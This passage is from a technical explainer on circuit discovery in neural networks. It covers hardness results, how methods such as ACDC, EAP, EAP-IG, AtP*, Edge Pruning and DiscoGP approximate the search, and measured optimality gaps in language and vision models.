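Because of these results, Adolfi and colleagues set a much easier goal, which is to find a sufficient circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it. Such a circuit is quasi-minimal, and binary search finds one quickly for given inputs.

1. Put the *n* components in any order. Removing none of them leaves the full network, which passes the test. Removing all *n* leaves the empty circuit, which fails.
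2. Keep two numbers, *low* and *high*, such that removing the first *low* components passes and removing the first *high* fails. They start at 0 and *n*.
3. Test the removal of a number of components halfway between them. If the remaining circuit passes, this number becomes the new *low*; otherwise it becomes the new *high*.
4. Stop when the two numbers differ by one. The circuit left after removing the first *low* components passes, and removing the next component breaks it.

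The XOR network from the previous section shows how much the result depends on the removal order. Suppose the search removes components from $v_6$ down to $v_1$. With three components removed, the remaining circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ passes. With four removed, $\{v_1, v_2\}$ fails. After two tests, the search returns the three-component circuit with $v_3$ as its breaking point. This is smaller than the five components that greedy deletion kept, because the search removed $v_4$ and $v_5$ together. In the opposite order, from $v_1$ up to $v_6$, both tests fail and the search returns the full network.

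Each test halves the range, so binary search needs about $\log_2 n$ tests. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, that is 15 tests. One pass of greedy deletion takes 32,491, and repeating the passes until nothing more can be removed could take up to 528 million. Binary search works even if the test is not monotone, because the circuits must switch from passing to failing somewhere along the order. Using gradients to put the least important components first tends to give smaller circuits. In experiments by Hadad and colleagues, binary search finished fastest but stopped at larger circuits than greedy deletion.

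Adolfi and colleagues use this result to interpret ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), Conmy and colleagues' version of greedy deletion. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but Adolfi and colleagues consider it well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains both its interesting results and the common complaints that its circuits contain superfluous parts, fail on new inputs and vary with the settings.

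This account is plausible, but it is not an experimental finding. Greedy deletion also does not fit it exactly. With a monotone test, one pass does better and ends at a subset-minimal circuit. For tests that are not monotone, Hadad and colleagues prove only that the pass visits a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, and the circuit it returns may not be quasi-minimal.

### From the worst case to a particular network

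It is tempting to conclude from these theorems that published circuits are larger than necessary. The argument would run as follows:

1. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem in NP. This is proved.
2. P ≠ NP. This is unproved but widely believed.
3. The discovery method runs in polynomial time. This is true of ACDC, and a method that took exponential time would be useless on a large model.
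4. Therefore, there are networks in which the method does not find the smallest circuit.
5. The network under study is one of them.

The argument shows that such networks exist, but not that GPT-2 small or any other trained network is one of them. The result about algorithms that are right in all but a few cases doesn't show this either, because those cases include every network one could construct, and trained networks may be a small and unusual fraction of these.

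An optimality gap can occur even when exact search is easy. The XOR network has only 64 subsets, so exhaustive search quickly finds the smallest circuit, yet greedy deletion returns one five times that size.

A heuristic may well find the smallest circuit in a particular network, but proving that no smaller one exists is difficult. Careful authors therefore don't call a circuit minimal without a proof. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for sufficient circuits in simulated brain networks, describes their sizes as "best-found, not proven minimal".

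### Objections to the hardness results

The theorems concern searches over the neurons of a multilayer perceptron, whereas language-model researchers usually search over the heads, MLP blocks and edges of a transformer. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results still bear on any search for neuron-level circuits in transformers, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons. The theorems do not show that search over coarser graphs is hard, even when there are too many subsets to enumerate. GPT-2 small, for example, has 156 heads and MLP blocks, which have about 9 × 10^46 subsets.

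Many of the proofs also use networks with a binary output, which the circuit must reproduce exactly, whereas practical methods accept a small divergence. Adolfi and colleagues note that continuous outputs do not necessarily make a problem easier. They leave open whether accepting a less faithful circuit would make it easier, and their approximation results concern only circuit size.

Another objection is that training may produce networks whose structure makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility and give redundancy as an example. If many circuits produce the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one, but the circuits are then competing explanations. Adolfi and colleagues add that the available evidence is against helpful structure, since heuristics often return unfaithful or non-minimal circuits. However, this evidence is weak, because heuristics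 can also fail on easy problems.

Deciding whether a system needs a particular input is intractable in general, but known structure can help. Simas could check the digit classifier on all 4.3 billion input combinations because the classifier was a decision tree. Each leaf gives a single prediction for a whole block of combinations, so comparing leaves was enough. Nobody has identified a comparable structure in trained transformers.

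Exact methods can also succeed on small networks. Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, sets of components whose removal breaks the full network. When the faithfulness test is monotone, a circuit is faithful exactly when it contains at least one component from every blocking set. In the earlier four-component example, where the faithful circuits are those containing $\{a, b\}$ or $\{a, c, d\}$, the minimal blocking sets are $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$. The smallest set that contains a component from each is $\{a, b\}$, so it is the smallest faithful circuit.

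Finding such a set is itself NP-complete, but existing solvers can often do it. Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. On the 31-neuron digit network, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons. In some runs the greedy circuit's size matched the bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists. That search covers 4,991 candidate sets, whereas a search for sets of up to three edges in GPT-2 small would cover almost six trillion.

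### Open questions

Adolfi and colleagues left several questions open, and no later result appears to have settled them as of December 2026. The table lists the open questions closest to circuit discovery alongside the settled cases.

| Problem | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of bounded size | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Subset-minimal circuit of bounded size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
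| Subset-minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
| Quasi-minimal circuit of any size | polynomial time | open |
| Patching set of bounded size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for all inputs still takes only about $\log_2 n$ binary search tests, but each test now has to cover every possible input, so binary search alone does not make the problem tractable.

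The most important open case in practice is finding a subset-minimal circuit of any size, which would satisfy many researchers even if a smaller circuit exists. Greedy deletion finds one in a single pass if the test is monotone, but nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm exists for other tests.

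## How the standard methods search and what each can miss

No known efficient method guarantees finding the smallest circuit, so the standard methods take shortcuts. Some score each edge separately and assume that the effects of removing several edges add up. Some delete edges one at a time without revisiting earlier decisions. Others replace the yes-or-no decision about each edge with a number that gradient descent can adjust. Each shortcut can fail even in networks with only two or three components.

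### Patching one component at a time

The simplest method scores each component *n* with the patching experiment described earlier. The score is the change in the chosen measure *L*, such as the logit difference, when *n* takes its corrupted value in a clean run:

$$I(n) = L(\text{clean run with } n \text{ patched}) - L(\text{clean run})$$

The components with the largest average effects over many prompt pairs then form the circuit. Scoring each component takes one forward pass (a run of the model) per pair, so scoring the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 pairs takes more than three million passes. Finer graphs require far more. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion patchable neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a single 1,024-token prompt.

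The scores are exact, but each describes the removal of one component while all the others stay intact. Suppose a network outputs max(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one:

- Patching *a* gives max(0, 1) = 1, an effect of 0.
- Patching *b* gives max(1, 0) = 1, also an effect of 0.
- Patching both gives max(0, 0) = 0, an effect of −1.

Two components that form an OR gate both end up at the bottom of the ranking, and a circuit without them outputs 0 instead of 1. The IOI name movers and their backups behave in much the same way.

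Patching in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, detects both inputs here but misses components that work only together, as in min(*a*, *b*). In a network with both kinds of gate, each direction misses some components.

Testing pairs of edges would reveal the OR gate, but GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs, and pairwise tests would still miss a gate with three interchangeable inputs. Averaging over prompts can also hide effects. If a component raises the measure by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of the estimated effect for each prompt pair before averaging.

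### Deleting edges one by one: ACDC

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, measures each edge's effect in the partly pruned network instead of the intact one. It works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and list its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn. Ablate the edge, together with all the edges deleted so far, and measure the average KL divergence from the full model.
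3. If this raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.

In symbols, if *H* is the current circuit, ACDC deletes the edge *e* when

$$D(H \setminus \{e\}) - D(H) < \tau$$

In the OR example, deleting *a* has no effect, so the search removes it. Input *b* is then necessary, so the search keeps it, and the circuit correctly outputs 1. Conmy and colleagues checked this on a one-layer transformer they built to compute OR. ACDC recovered one of the two inputs, while a gradient-based ranking recovered neither. ACDC's circuit is faithful and small but incomplete, and only the order of the tests determines which input it contains.

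The order can also make the circuit less faithful. Suppose two edges contribute 0.2 and 0.1 to an output of 0.3, and the divergence is the square of the error, which is roughly how KL divergence behaves for small changes. With a threshold of 0.045, the two orders give different results:

| Order of tests | First edge | Second edge | Edge kept | Final divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, then 0.1 | rise of 0.04, deleted | rise of 0.05, kept | 0.1 | 0.04 |
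| 0.1, then 0.2 | rise of 0.01, deleted | rise of 0.08, kept | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Both circuits have one edge, but the first has four times the divergence of the second. ACDC deletes any edge whose effect is below the threshold when it tests that edge, even if an edge it tests later matters less. Swapping the two edges afterwards would repair the first circuit, but ACDC never restores a deleted edge.

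In most of their experiments, Conmy and colleagues tested later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. They got better results on a task about continuing repeated text when they reversed the order of the heads. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so it shouldn't affect which circuit is best.

ACDC also doesn't revisit the edges it has kept. Suppose a component adds up many weak signals and passes the total to the output. ACDC tests the edge to the output first and keeps it, because it carries the whole total. It then tests the edges into the component, and may delete them all if each deletion raises the divergence by less than τ. The component now receives only corrupted information, so its edge to the output is useless. In their main IOI experiment, Conmy and colleagues removed such edges, which were on no path from the input. This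 makes the circuit smaller but does not restore the lost signal.

As this example suggests, the threshold limits the damage from each deletion, not the total damage. With a threshold of 0.01, 30,000 deletions could in principle raise the divergence to almost 300 nats, so the resulting limit on the total is too loose to be useful. In the greedy deletion that Hadad and colleagues analysed, by contrast, every candidate circuit has to pass the same fixed test. Their proof that greedy deletion ends at a subset-minimal circuit under a monotone test therefore does not cover ACDC.

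There is no natural threshold, and the choice makes a large difference. Conmy and colleagues applied ACDC to a four-layer model that fills in variable names in Python documentation. Raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.095 reduced the number of edges kept from 258 to 34, out of 1,377, but increased the divergence from 0.33 to 1.2.

ACDC can behave erratically if the aim is to match the model's logit difference instead of minimising KL divergence. Deleting a helpful edge lowers the circuit's logit difference, which brings it closer to the model's if it was too high but further away if it was too low. Whether ACDC keeps an edge can therefore depend on when it tests that edge. In one run on the IOI task, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with about 3.55 for the circuit found by hand.

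The search requires one test per edge, and every test covers all the prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues measured run times of 5.2 hours for 200 IOI prompts and 11.3 hours for 400 on a single H100 graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 prompts would take almost four months.

### Estimating effects with gradients: EAP

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the separate patching experiments with an estimate for all edges at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the edge from component *u* to component *v* by

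$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ is the rate at which *L* changes with the input to *v*, measured on the clean run. The score multiplies the change in *u*'s output by this rate, which would give the exact effect of the patch if *L* were linear in that input.

EAP needs two forward passes, one on each prompt, to get the activations. One backward pass, the computation that supplies gradients during training, then gives the rates for all the components. GPT-2 small has 157 places where edges start and 445 where they end, counting each head's three inputs separately. Each edge's score combines one activation difference with one gradient, so 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to compute all 32,491 scores. Bhaskar and colleagues found that EAP took 21 seconds and ACDC took 5.2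 hours on the same 200 prompts.

The estimate fails where the function is flat at the clean value but not further away, a problem known as saturation. For example, if $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, patching *x* from its clean value of 3 to a corrupted value of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at *x* = 3 is 0, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. Patching in the opposite direction, from 0 to 3, produces an overestimate. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is (3 − 0) × 1 = 3, while the true effect is 1.

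Syed and colleagues compared estimated and true effects in the model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were on average about twice as large. For the edge with the most extreme estimate, they gradually moved the activation from its clean value to its corrupted value. The effect levelled off along the way, so the initial slope was misleading.

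The measure can also have a zero gradient. The KL divergence from the full model can't be negative and is zero when nothing is patched. The clean run is therefore at a minimum of the KL divergence, where the gradient is zero, so every edge would get a score of 0. EAP has to use another measure, such as logit difference. Even a perfect estimate would only reproduce the effect of patching one edge at a time, which is zero for both inputs of the OR gate.

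### Averaging gradients along a path: EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues reduce the saturation problem by measuring the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Their method borrows a technique called integrated gradients, hence the name EAP-IG. If *z* and *z′* are the embedded clean and corrupted prompts, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

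In the saturation example, the path runs from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 on the first third and 0 on the rest, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying this average by the change of −3 gives −1, the true effect.

This assumes averaging over the entire path. With *m* = 5, the number of steps Hanna and colleagues use, the gradient is measured at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. Only the first point is on the slope, so the estimate is −3 × 1/5 = −0.6. With two steps it is still 0, and with 50 it is −0.96. The inventors of integrated gradients recommended 20 to 300 steps, but Hanna and colleagues found that using more than two barely changed their circuits' faithfulness. They suggest that accurate scores may matter little, or that the clean and corrupted prompts are so similar that a few points are enough. Averaging the gradients at the two ends, which would give −1.5 in the example, produced similarly faithful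 circuits on five of six tasks.

EAP-IG can score the OR gate correctly, although exact patching cannot. For example, the gate can be written as 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*), which equals max(*a*, *b*) whenever both inputs are 0 or 1. Blending the prompts moves *a* and *b* from 0 to 1 together. The gradient for each input is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, so each input gets a score of −0.5. The two scores add up to the joint effect of −1.

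This may help explain why EAP-IG finds more faithful circuits than EAP without being clearly better at estimating the effect of a patch. Hanna and colleagues found that the two methods had nearly the same average error. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the true effects, above 0.8 on every task, but EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG did better mainly at identifying the 50 or so most important edges.

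More steps would not make the scores exact in a deep network. In the example, *x* moves in a straight line from one value to the other, but a model's internal activations usually follow curves as its input is blended from one prompt to the other. The formula still multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference. Another version blends each component's output instead of the prompts. It needs more computation in deeper models, and Hanna and colleagues found it about as faithful as theirs. Their version takes about five times as long as EAP and also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is no longer zero once the prompt is partly corrupted.

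### Correcting for saturation and cancellation: AtP*

AtP\*, a method from Kramár and colleagues, addresses two causes of underestimated effects. It scores components instead of edges but starts from the same gradient formula.

One cause is saturated attention. A head divides its attention among tokens with a softmax function, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens, a score difference of 10 gives the first one a weight of 0.99995. If a patch changes the difference to −10, that weight falls by nearly 1. But the softmax is almost flat at the clean value, so the linear estimate is a fall of only 0.0009. AtP\* therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

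The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −1, an error of about 11%, the estimated total is 0 and the component drops to the bottom of the ranking.

To prevent this, AtP\* recalculates the scores once per layer with the gradients through that layer blocked, then averages the absolute values. If the indirect effect in the example goes through a single layer of a 12-layer model, blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect of 1. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the cancellation in place. The method divides the sum by 11 instead of 12 because the component's own layer contributes nothing, which gives a score of 0.09. This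 is close to the true effect of 0.1 only by coincidence, but the component no longer ranks at the bottom. The method requires one extra backward pass per layer.

Kramár and colleagues looked for signs that cancellation had caused the misses this step corrected. In the three most significant cases, two components had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if cancellation was the cause. The third had no direct effect, so either its indirect effects cancelled one another or the miss had another cause.

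They recommend patching the highest-ranked components afterwards to expose overestimates. To check for important components ranked lower, they patch random subsets of the rest and derive a statistical bound on the size of any effect the ranking missed. Such guarantees are rare for fast methods, but this one covers the effects of single components, not the quality of a circuit.

### From scores to a circuit

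Scoring edges and selecting them are separate steps, and each can introduce errors. The simplest way to select edges is to keep the *n* with the highest absolute scores, as Syed and colleagues do. Ranking by signed scores instead would leave out components that work against the right answer.

The top *n* edges may not connect the input to the output. Suppose a network has two routes, one through component A and one through B, and the estimated scores are as follows:

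| Route | Edge from the input | Edge to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Through A | 5 | 1 |
| Through B | 2 | 3 |

The top two edges are the one into A and the one out of B. They don't form a route, so no information gets through.

Hanna and colleagues instead grow the circuit from the output. At each step they add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit, along with the component where that edge starts. In the example, this selects the edge from B to the output (score 3) and then the edge from the input to B (score 2), which completes a route. The route through A has a higher total score, but the search misses it because its strong edge, from the input to A, can be added only after the weak edge from A to the output. Hanna and colleagues suspect that finding the best connected set of edges is NP-hard.

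Growing a circuit from the output also doesn't ensure that it reaches the input. On a subject–verb agreement task, with prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", many of the heads that EAP selected had no incoming edges. Removing such dead ends left nothing of the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits and reduced a 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges. EAP had given too low a score to an edge that is essential for the task, the one from the input to the first MLP block.

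Fixed edge scores can also miss redundancy. If the OR gate gains a third component, so that the output is max(*a*, *b*) + 0.4*c* and all three inputs are 1, ideal EAP-IG scores are 0.5 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.4 for *c*, ignoring signs. The top two edges are those from *a* and *b*, which give an output of 1, but *a* and *c* together give the full 1.4. Once *a* is in the circuit, *b* adds nothing, yet its score stays at 0.5. An exact solver, such as one based on integer programming, would choose the same wrong pair if it only maximised the total score. ACDC with a small enough threshold would delete either *a* or *b* and keep *c*.

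One remedy is to test the circuit again after each addition, as *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) does for a model that predicts radar signals from recordings of human movement. It repeatedly adds whichever component most improves the circuit until the circuit passes, then removes any new component that is unnecessary. To meet a stricter threshold, it starts from the previous circuit and never removes that circuit's components. Each circuit is therefore minimal only among those that contain its predecessor, and a poor early choice stays in all later circuits. The model has just 18 components and so 262,144 possible subsets, few enough to consider testing them all.

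Adding components one by one can also miss components that are useful only together. In min(*a*, *b*), for example, adding either *a* or *b* to an empty circuit brings no improvement, so the search may not start with either.

### Training a mask: Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, avoids separate scores and adjusts all the edges together. Each edge gets a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1, the edge carries its clean activation; at 0, the corrupted one; and in between, a mixture of the two. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent changes the masks to minimise

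$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

where *s* is the current sparsity (the proportion of edges removed) and *t* is a target that rises during training. The method also adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, increasing the pressure when sparsity lags behind the target. At the end it rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

Changing many masks at once can remove components that cancel each other, which greedy deletion cannot do. For example, suppose three units contribute *x*, *x* and −*x*, for an output of *x*. Their masks $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ start at 1, and training minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on the sum of the masks. At first all three masks shrink, which makes the output too small. The error term then begins to counteract the penalty on $z_1$ and $z_2$ while pushing $z_3$ down further. When $z_3$ reaches 0, the other two are near 0.5 and the output is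 still close to *x*.

A circuit must either include or exclude each unit, so mask values of one half have to be rounded. Rounding both up gives an output of 2*x*, and rounding both down gives 0. The correct solution keeps exactly one of the two units, but the mask values are equal, so they give no basis for choosing between them.

Edge Pruning counters this by adding random noise that sets many of the masks to exactly 0 or 1 at any moment during training. If the two remaining masks in the example were each 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output would be right only half the time. It would always be right if one mask stayed at 1 and the other at 0, so training pushes them towards those values. Chance determines which unit survives. Bhaskar and colleagues did find that different random seeds gave circuits with similar faithfulness but different edges.

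The two possible outcomes in this example are equally good, but training can also settle on a worse one. Suppose the output is the larger of two signals, one passing through *b* and the other through *c* and *d*. If *b* happens to close first, the masks of *c* and *d* stay near 1 because the output now depends on them. Opening *b* slightly would increase the penalty without changing the output, since the other signal would still be larger. Gradient descent therefore stays at the larger circuit, a local optimum, even though opening *b* fully and closing *c* and *d* would give a circuit with one fewer component.

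Some rounding error remains in practice despite the noise. Bhaskar and colleagues set the share of edges to keep equal to the average mask value, then search for the cutoff that keeps this share. The cutoff usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8. If ten equally useful edges all had a mask of 0.6, this rule would call for keeping six, but the masks would give no basis for choosing which six. The training loss applies to the masks before rounding, so one has to measure the final circuit's faithfulness separately.

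The optimisation also needs some tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues had difficulty reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each component that can switch off all its outgoing edges together. For a tiny transformer that reverses lists, they found the penalty strength hard to set until they increased the number of training steps to 6,000.

A typical run on GPT-2 small takes about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. For CodeLlama-13B, each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 H100 processors, or about 1,120 processor-hours. The method uses more memory than ordinary pruning because each component may receive a different mixture of earlier activations, so these must be stored separately rather than as a single sum.

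### Hard choices during training: DiscoGP

DiscoGP, introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, also trains masks, but it uses only the values 0 and 1 when it runs the model. Each edge has an adjustable number $l_e$. As Chen and colleagues set out in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, DiscoGP adds noise to this number and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1:

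$$s_e = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_e - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{T}\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the temperature *T* controls how close the scores are to 0 or 1. If edges count as open when their scores exceed 0.5, each edge is open with probability $\sigma(l_e)$. DiscoGP's sparsity penalty is the average of $\sigma(l_e)$ over all edges, which is then the expected share of open edges.

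A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, since small changes in $l_e$ usually don't change the mask's value. DiscoGP therefore runs the model with the hard mask but updates $l_e$ with the gradient of the smooth score, a technique called the straight-through estimator. The model then never depends on edges with mask values between 0 and 1 during training. But the gradient belongs to a different function from the one that produced the output, so following it may not lead to a better circuit. Random noise and local optima also affect DiscoGP, as they do Edge Pruning.

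DiscoGP also pursues a different goal. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The middle term requires the network to perform badly once the circuit is removed. In the OR example, a circuit that contains only *a* violates this requirement because *b* can still do the task. If $\lambda_c$ is large enough compared with $\lambda_s$, the best circuit includes both inputs, whereas ACDC keeps only one.

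DiscoGP replaces missing edges with zero, so the circuit must work without any information from a corrupted prompt. It can also mask individual weights inside the components, which makes the search space far larger.

### Combining the methods

A fast method can narrow the search for a slower one. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) run EAP before Edge Pruning and use the EAP scores to set the initial masks. On the IOI task, the combination took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone and 4 for EAP alone.

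Running EAP before Edge Pruning can lose important edges if EAP removes too many, since Edge Pruning cannot restore them. When Gu and colleagues used EAP alone to find a very small circuit, it dropped some of the S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name. These heads had low individual scores, possibly because they work together. With a lenient EAP cutoff, the combined method kept all four. Gu and colleagues tested only one task on one model and did not optimise the cutoff, so a safe setting for other tasks is unknown.

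The table lists each method's main approximation and strongest general guarantee. None of these guarantees bounds how far the circuit a method finds can be from the best circuit.

| Method | Approximation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Single-component patching | Treats the effects of separate patches as additive | Exact effect of each single patch |
| ACDC | Decides on one edge at a time, in a fixed order | Each deletion raised the divergence by less than the threshold |
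| EAP | Treats the measure as linear in each activation | None |
| EAP-IG | Uses the average gradient over blends of two prompts | None |
| AtP\* | Treats the model as linear after the attention weights | Optional statistical bound on missed single-component effects |
| Top-*n* selection | Ignores how edges depend on one another | Highest total score for *n* edges |
| Greedy growth from the output | Adds the best available edge without looking ahead | Every component has a path to the output |
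| Edge Pruning | Trains fractional masks, then rounds them | None |
| DiscoGP | Updates hard masks with the gradients of smooth ones | None |

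## How large the gap is where it has been measured

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have certified the optimality gap of a complete circuit in a large language model. Doing so would require knowing the size of the smallest faithful circuit or a good lower bound on it, which researchers have only for small networks and for small groups of components within larger ones. For circuits of realistic size, they can compare a method's circuit with the smallest one found by other methods. This can show that a circuit is larger than necessary, but it can't prove that a circuit is as small as possible.

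### Every subset of 12 neurons

A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, could test every subset of 12 MLP neurons in each of three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The prompts were two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step leads to Simba and the second to the answer, Scar. Yavuz ran each model on the first step alone, stored the neurons' activations at the last token, and copied them into the run on the full question. The answer counted as flipped if the model then gave "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar".

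For each question, Yavuz selected the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six according to a gradient estimate. Patching all 12 flipped the answer in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, while patching 12 random neurons never did. The table shows how few of the 12 were enough to flip the answer in those 28 cases.

| Model | Smallest subset that flips the answer, by question | Median |
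|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 2 |

In every case, a group smaller than the full one also worked. The full group was a median of three times as large as necessary in Qwen and six times as large in the other two models, and in eight cases a single neuron was enough. These ratios show how much a successful intervention on a group can overstate the number of components needed. They do not measure the error of a search for small sets, because Yavuz fixed the group size at 12 in advance.

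A simple search would probably have done well within these groups. If the effects of neurons added up exactly, adding the strongest neurons first would always flip the answer with the fewest neurons. In Yavuz's data, a scaled sum of single-neuron effects typically explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted noticeably. The way the neurons were selected may partly explain this regularity, because it favours neurons that matter individually and can miss those that matter only in combination.

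Testing every subset can also show that no solution exists. In the four cases where the full group of 12 neurons failed to flip the answer, no smaller subset succeeded either, though one might have if some of the neurons had worked against the rest. In a separate test on capital cities, zero-ablating 12 selected neurons in a smaller Qwen model reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, and no subset reduced it by half.

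The main limitation is that these sets are optimal only among the 12 selected neurons. A smaller set might exist elsewhere in the model, or at earlier tokens, which Yavuz did not patch. The sizes also depend on how strongly the model initially preferred the right answer, since a weak preference takes less to overturn. A set that flips an answer is not a circuit, because it overrides a behaviour instead of reproducing it. Part of the effect was simply disruption, since copying activations from an unrelated two-step question, which contained nothing about Simba, typically removed 85% to 92% of the model's preference for the right answer.

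Senthil Kumar's subset tests, described earlier, did concern circuits that reproduce a behaviour, but they too covered only subsets of what a search had already returned.

### Lower bounds from blocking sets

A lower bound on circuit size can show that a circuit is close to the smallest possible even if nobody has found the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues derive such a bound from the blocking sets described earlier, whose removal makes the full network fail the test. If the test is monotone, every faithful circuit contains at least one component from each blocking set. A circuit with none would lie within the network that remains after removing that set. That network fails the test, so by monotonicity the circuit fails too. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore at least as large as the smallest set that contains a component from each known blocking set.

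Hadad and colleagues build up the list in order of size. In the earlier four-component network, a circuit is faithful if it contains $\{a, b\}$ or $\{a, c, d\}$. The search for blocking sets goes as follows:

1. Remove single components. Only the removal of *a* breaks the network, so the list is $\{a\}$ and the lower bound is 1. The circuit $\{a\}$ fails the test, so the search continues.
2. Remove pairs that do not include *a*. Removing *b* and *c* breaks the network, as does removing *b* and *d*. Removing *c* and *d* does not, because $\{a, b\}$ still works.
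3. The list is now $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$. The smallest set with a component from each is $\{a, b\}$, so the bound is 2. This set passes the test, so it is the smallest circuit.

If an unlucky greedy search had returned $\{a, c, d\}$, this result would certify a gap of exactly one component.

The method can give a wrong answer if the test is not monotone. In the XOR network, removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ breaks the output, so each is a blocking set by itself. The method would give a lower bound of 5 and classify the five-component circuit as optimal, although $v_1$ alone is faithful.

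Hadad and colleagues tried the method on their digit classifier. Its layers have 13, 11 and 10 neurons, or 34 in all, although they give the total as 31 when describing the network. For each of 50 images, they looked for a circuit that kept the correct digit's logit within 2.0 of the full model's. This had to hold for every input within 0.01 of the image, while the ablated neurons took values from inputs within 0.012 of the image.

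No circuit was smaller than its lower bound. In some runs, greedy deletion matched the bound, so the gap was zero. In some, the set that gave the bound was itself faithful, so the gap is exactly the difference between the circuit's size and the bound. In the remaining runs, the gap is at most that difference. Hadad and colleagues excluded one run in which the empty circuit passed the test.

Matching the bound proves that a circuit is optimal only if the test is monotone, and the condition that guarantees monotonicity is hard to meet in a layered network. No circuit fell below its bound, which is encouraging but is not a proof.

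Redundancy weakens these bounds. If any one of four neurons can perform a step that the network needs, only removing all four breaks the network. A search that stops at sets of three, as Hadad and colleagues' did, misses this blocking set, so the bound may be one neuron too low. The IOI circuit has this kind of redundancy in its backup name movers, so good bounds for language models may require much larger blocking sets.

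Running time is another obstacle. Hadad and colleagues compared two versions of greedy deletion on four vision networks. The fast version tested each candidate circuit on a few images. The slow version used a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network's outputs, to check every input in a small region around those images.

| Network | Average size, fast version | Fast circuits that hold across the region | Average size, slow version | Average time, slow version |
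|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
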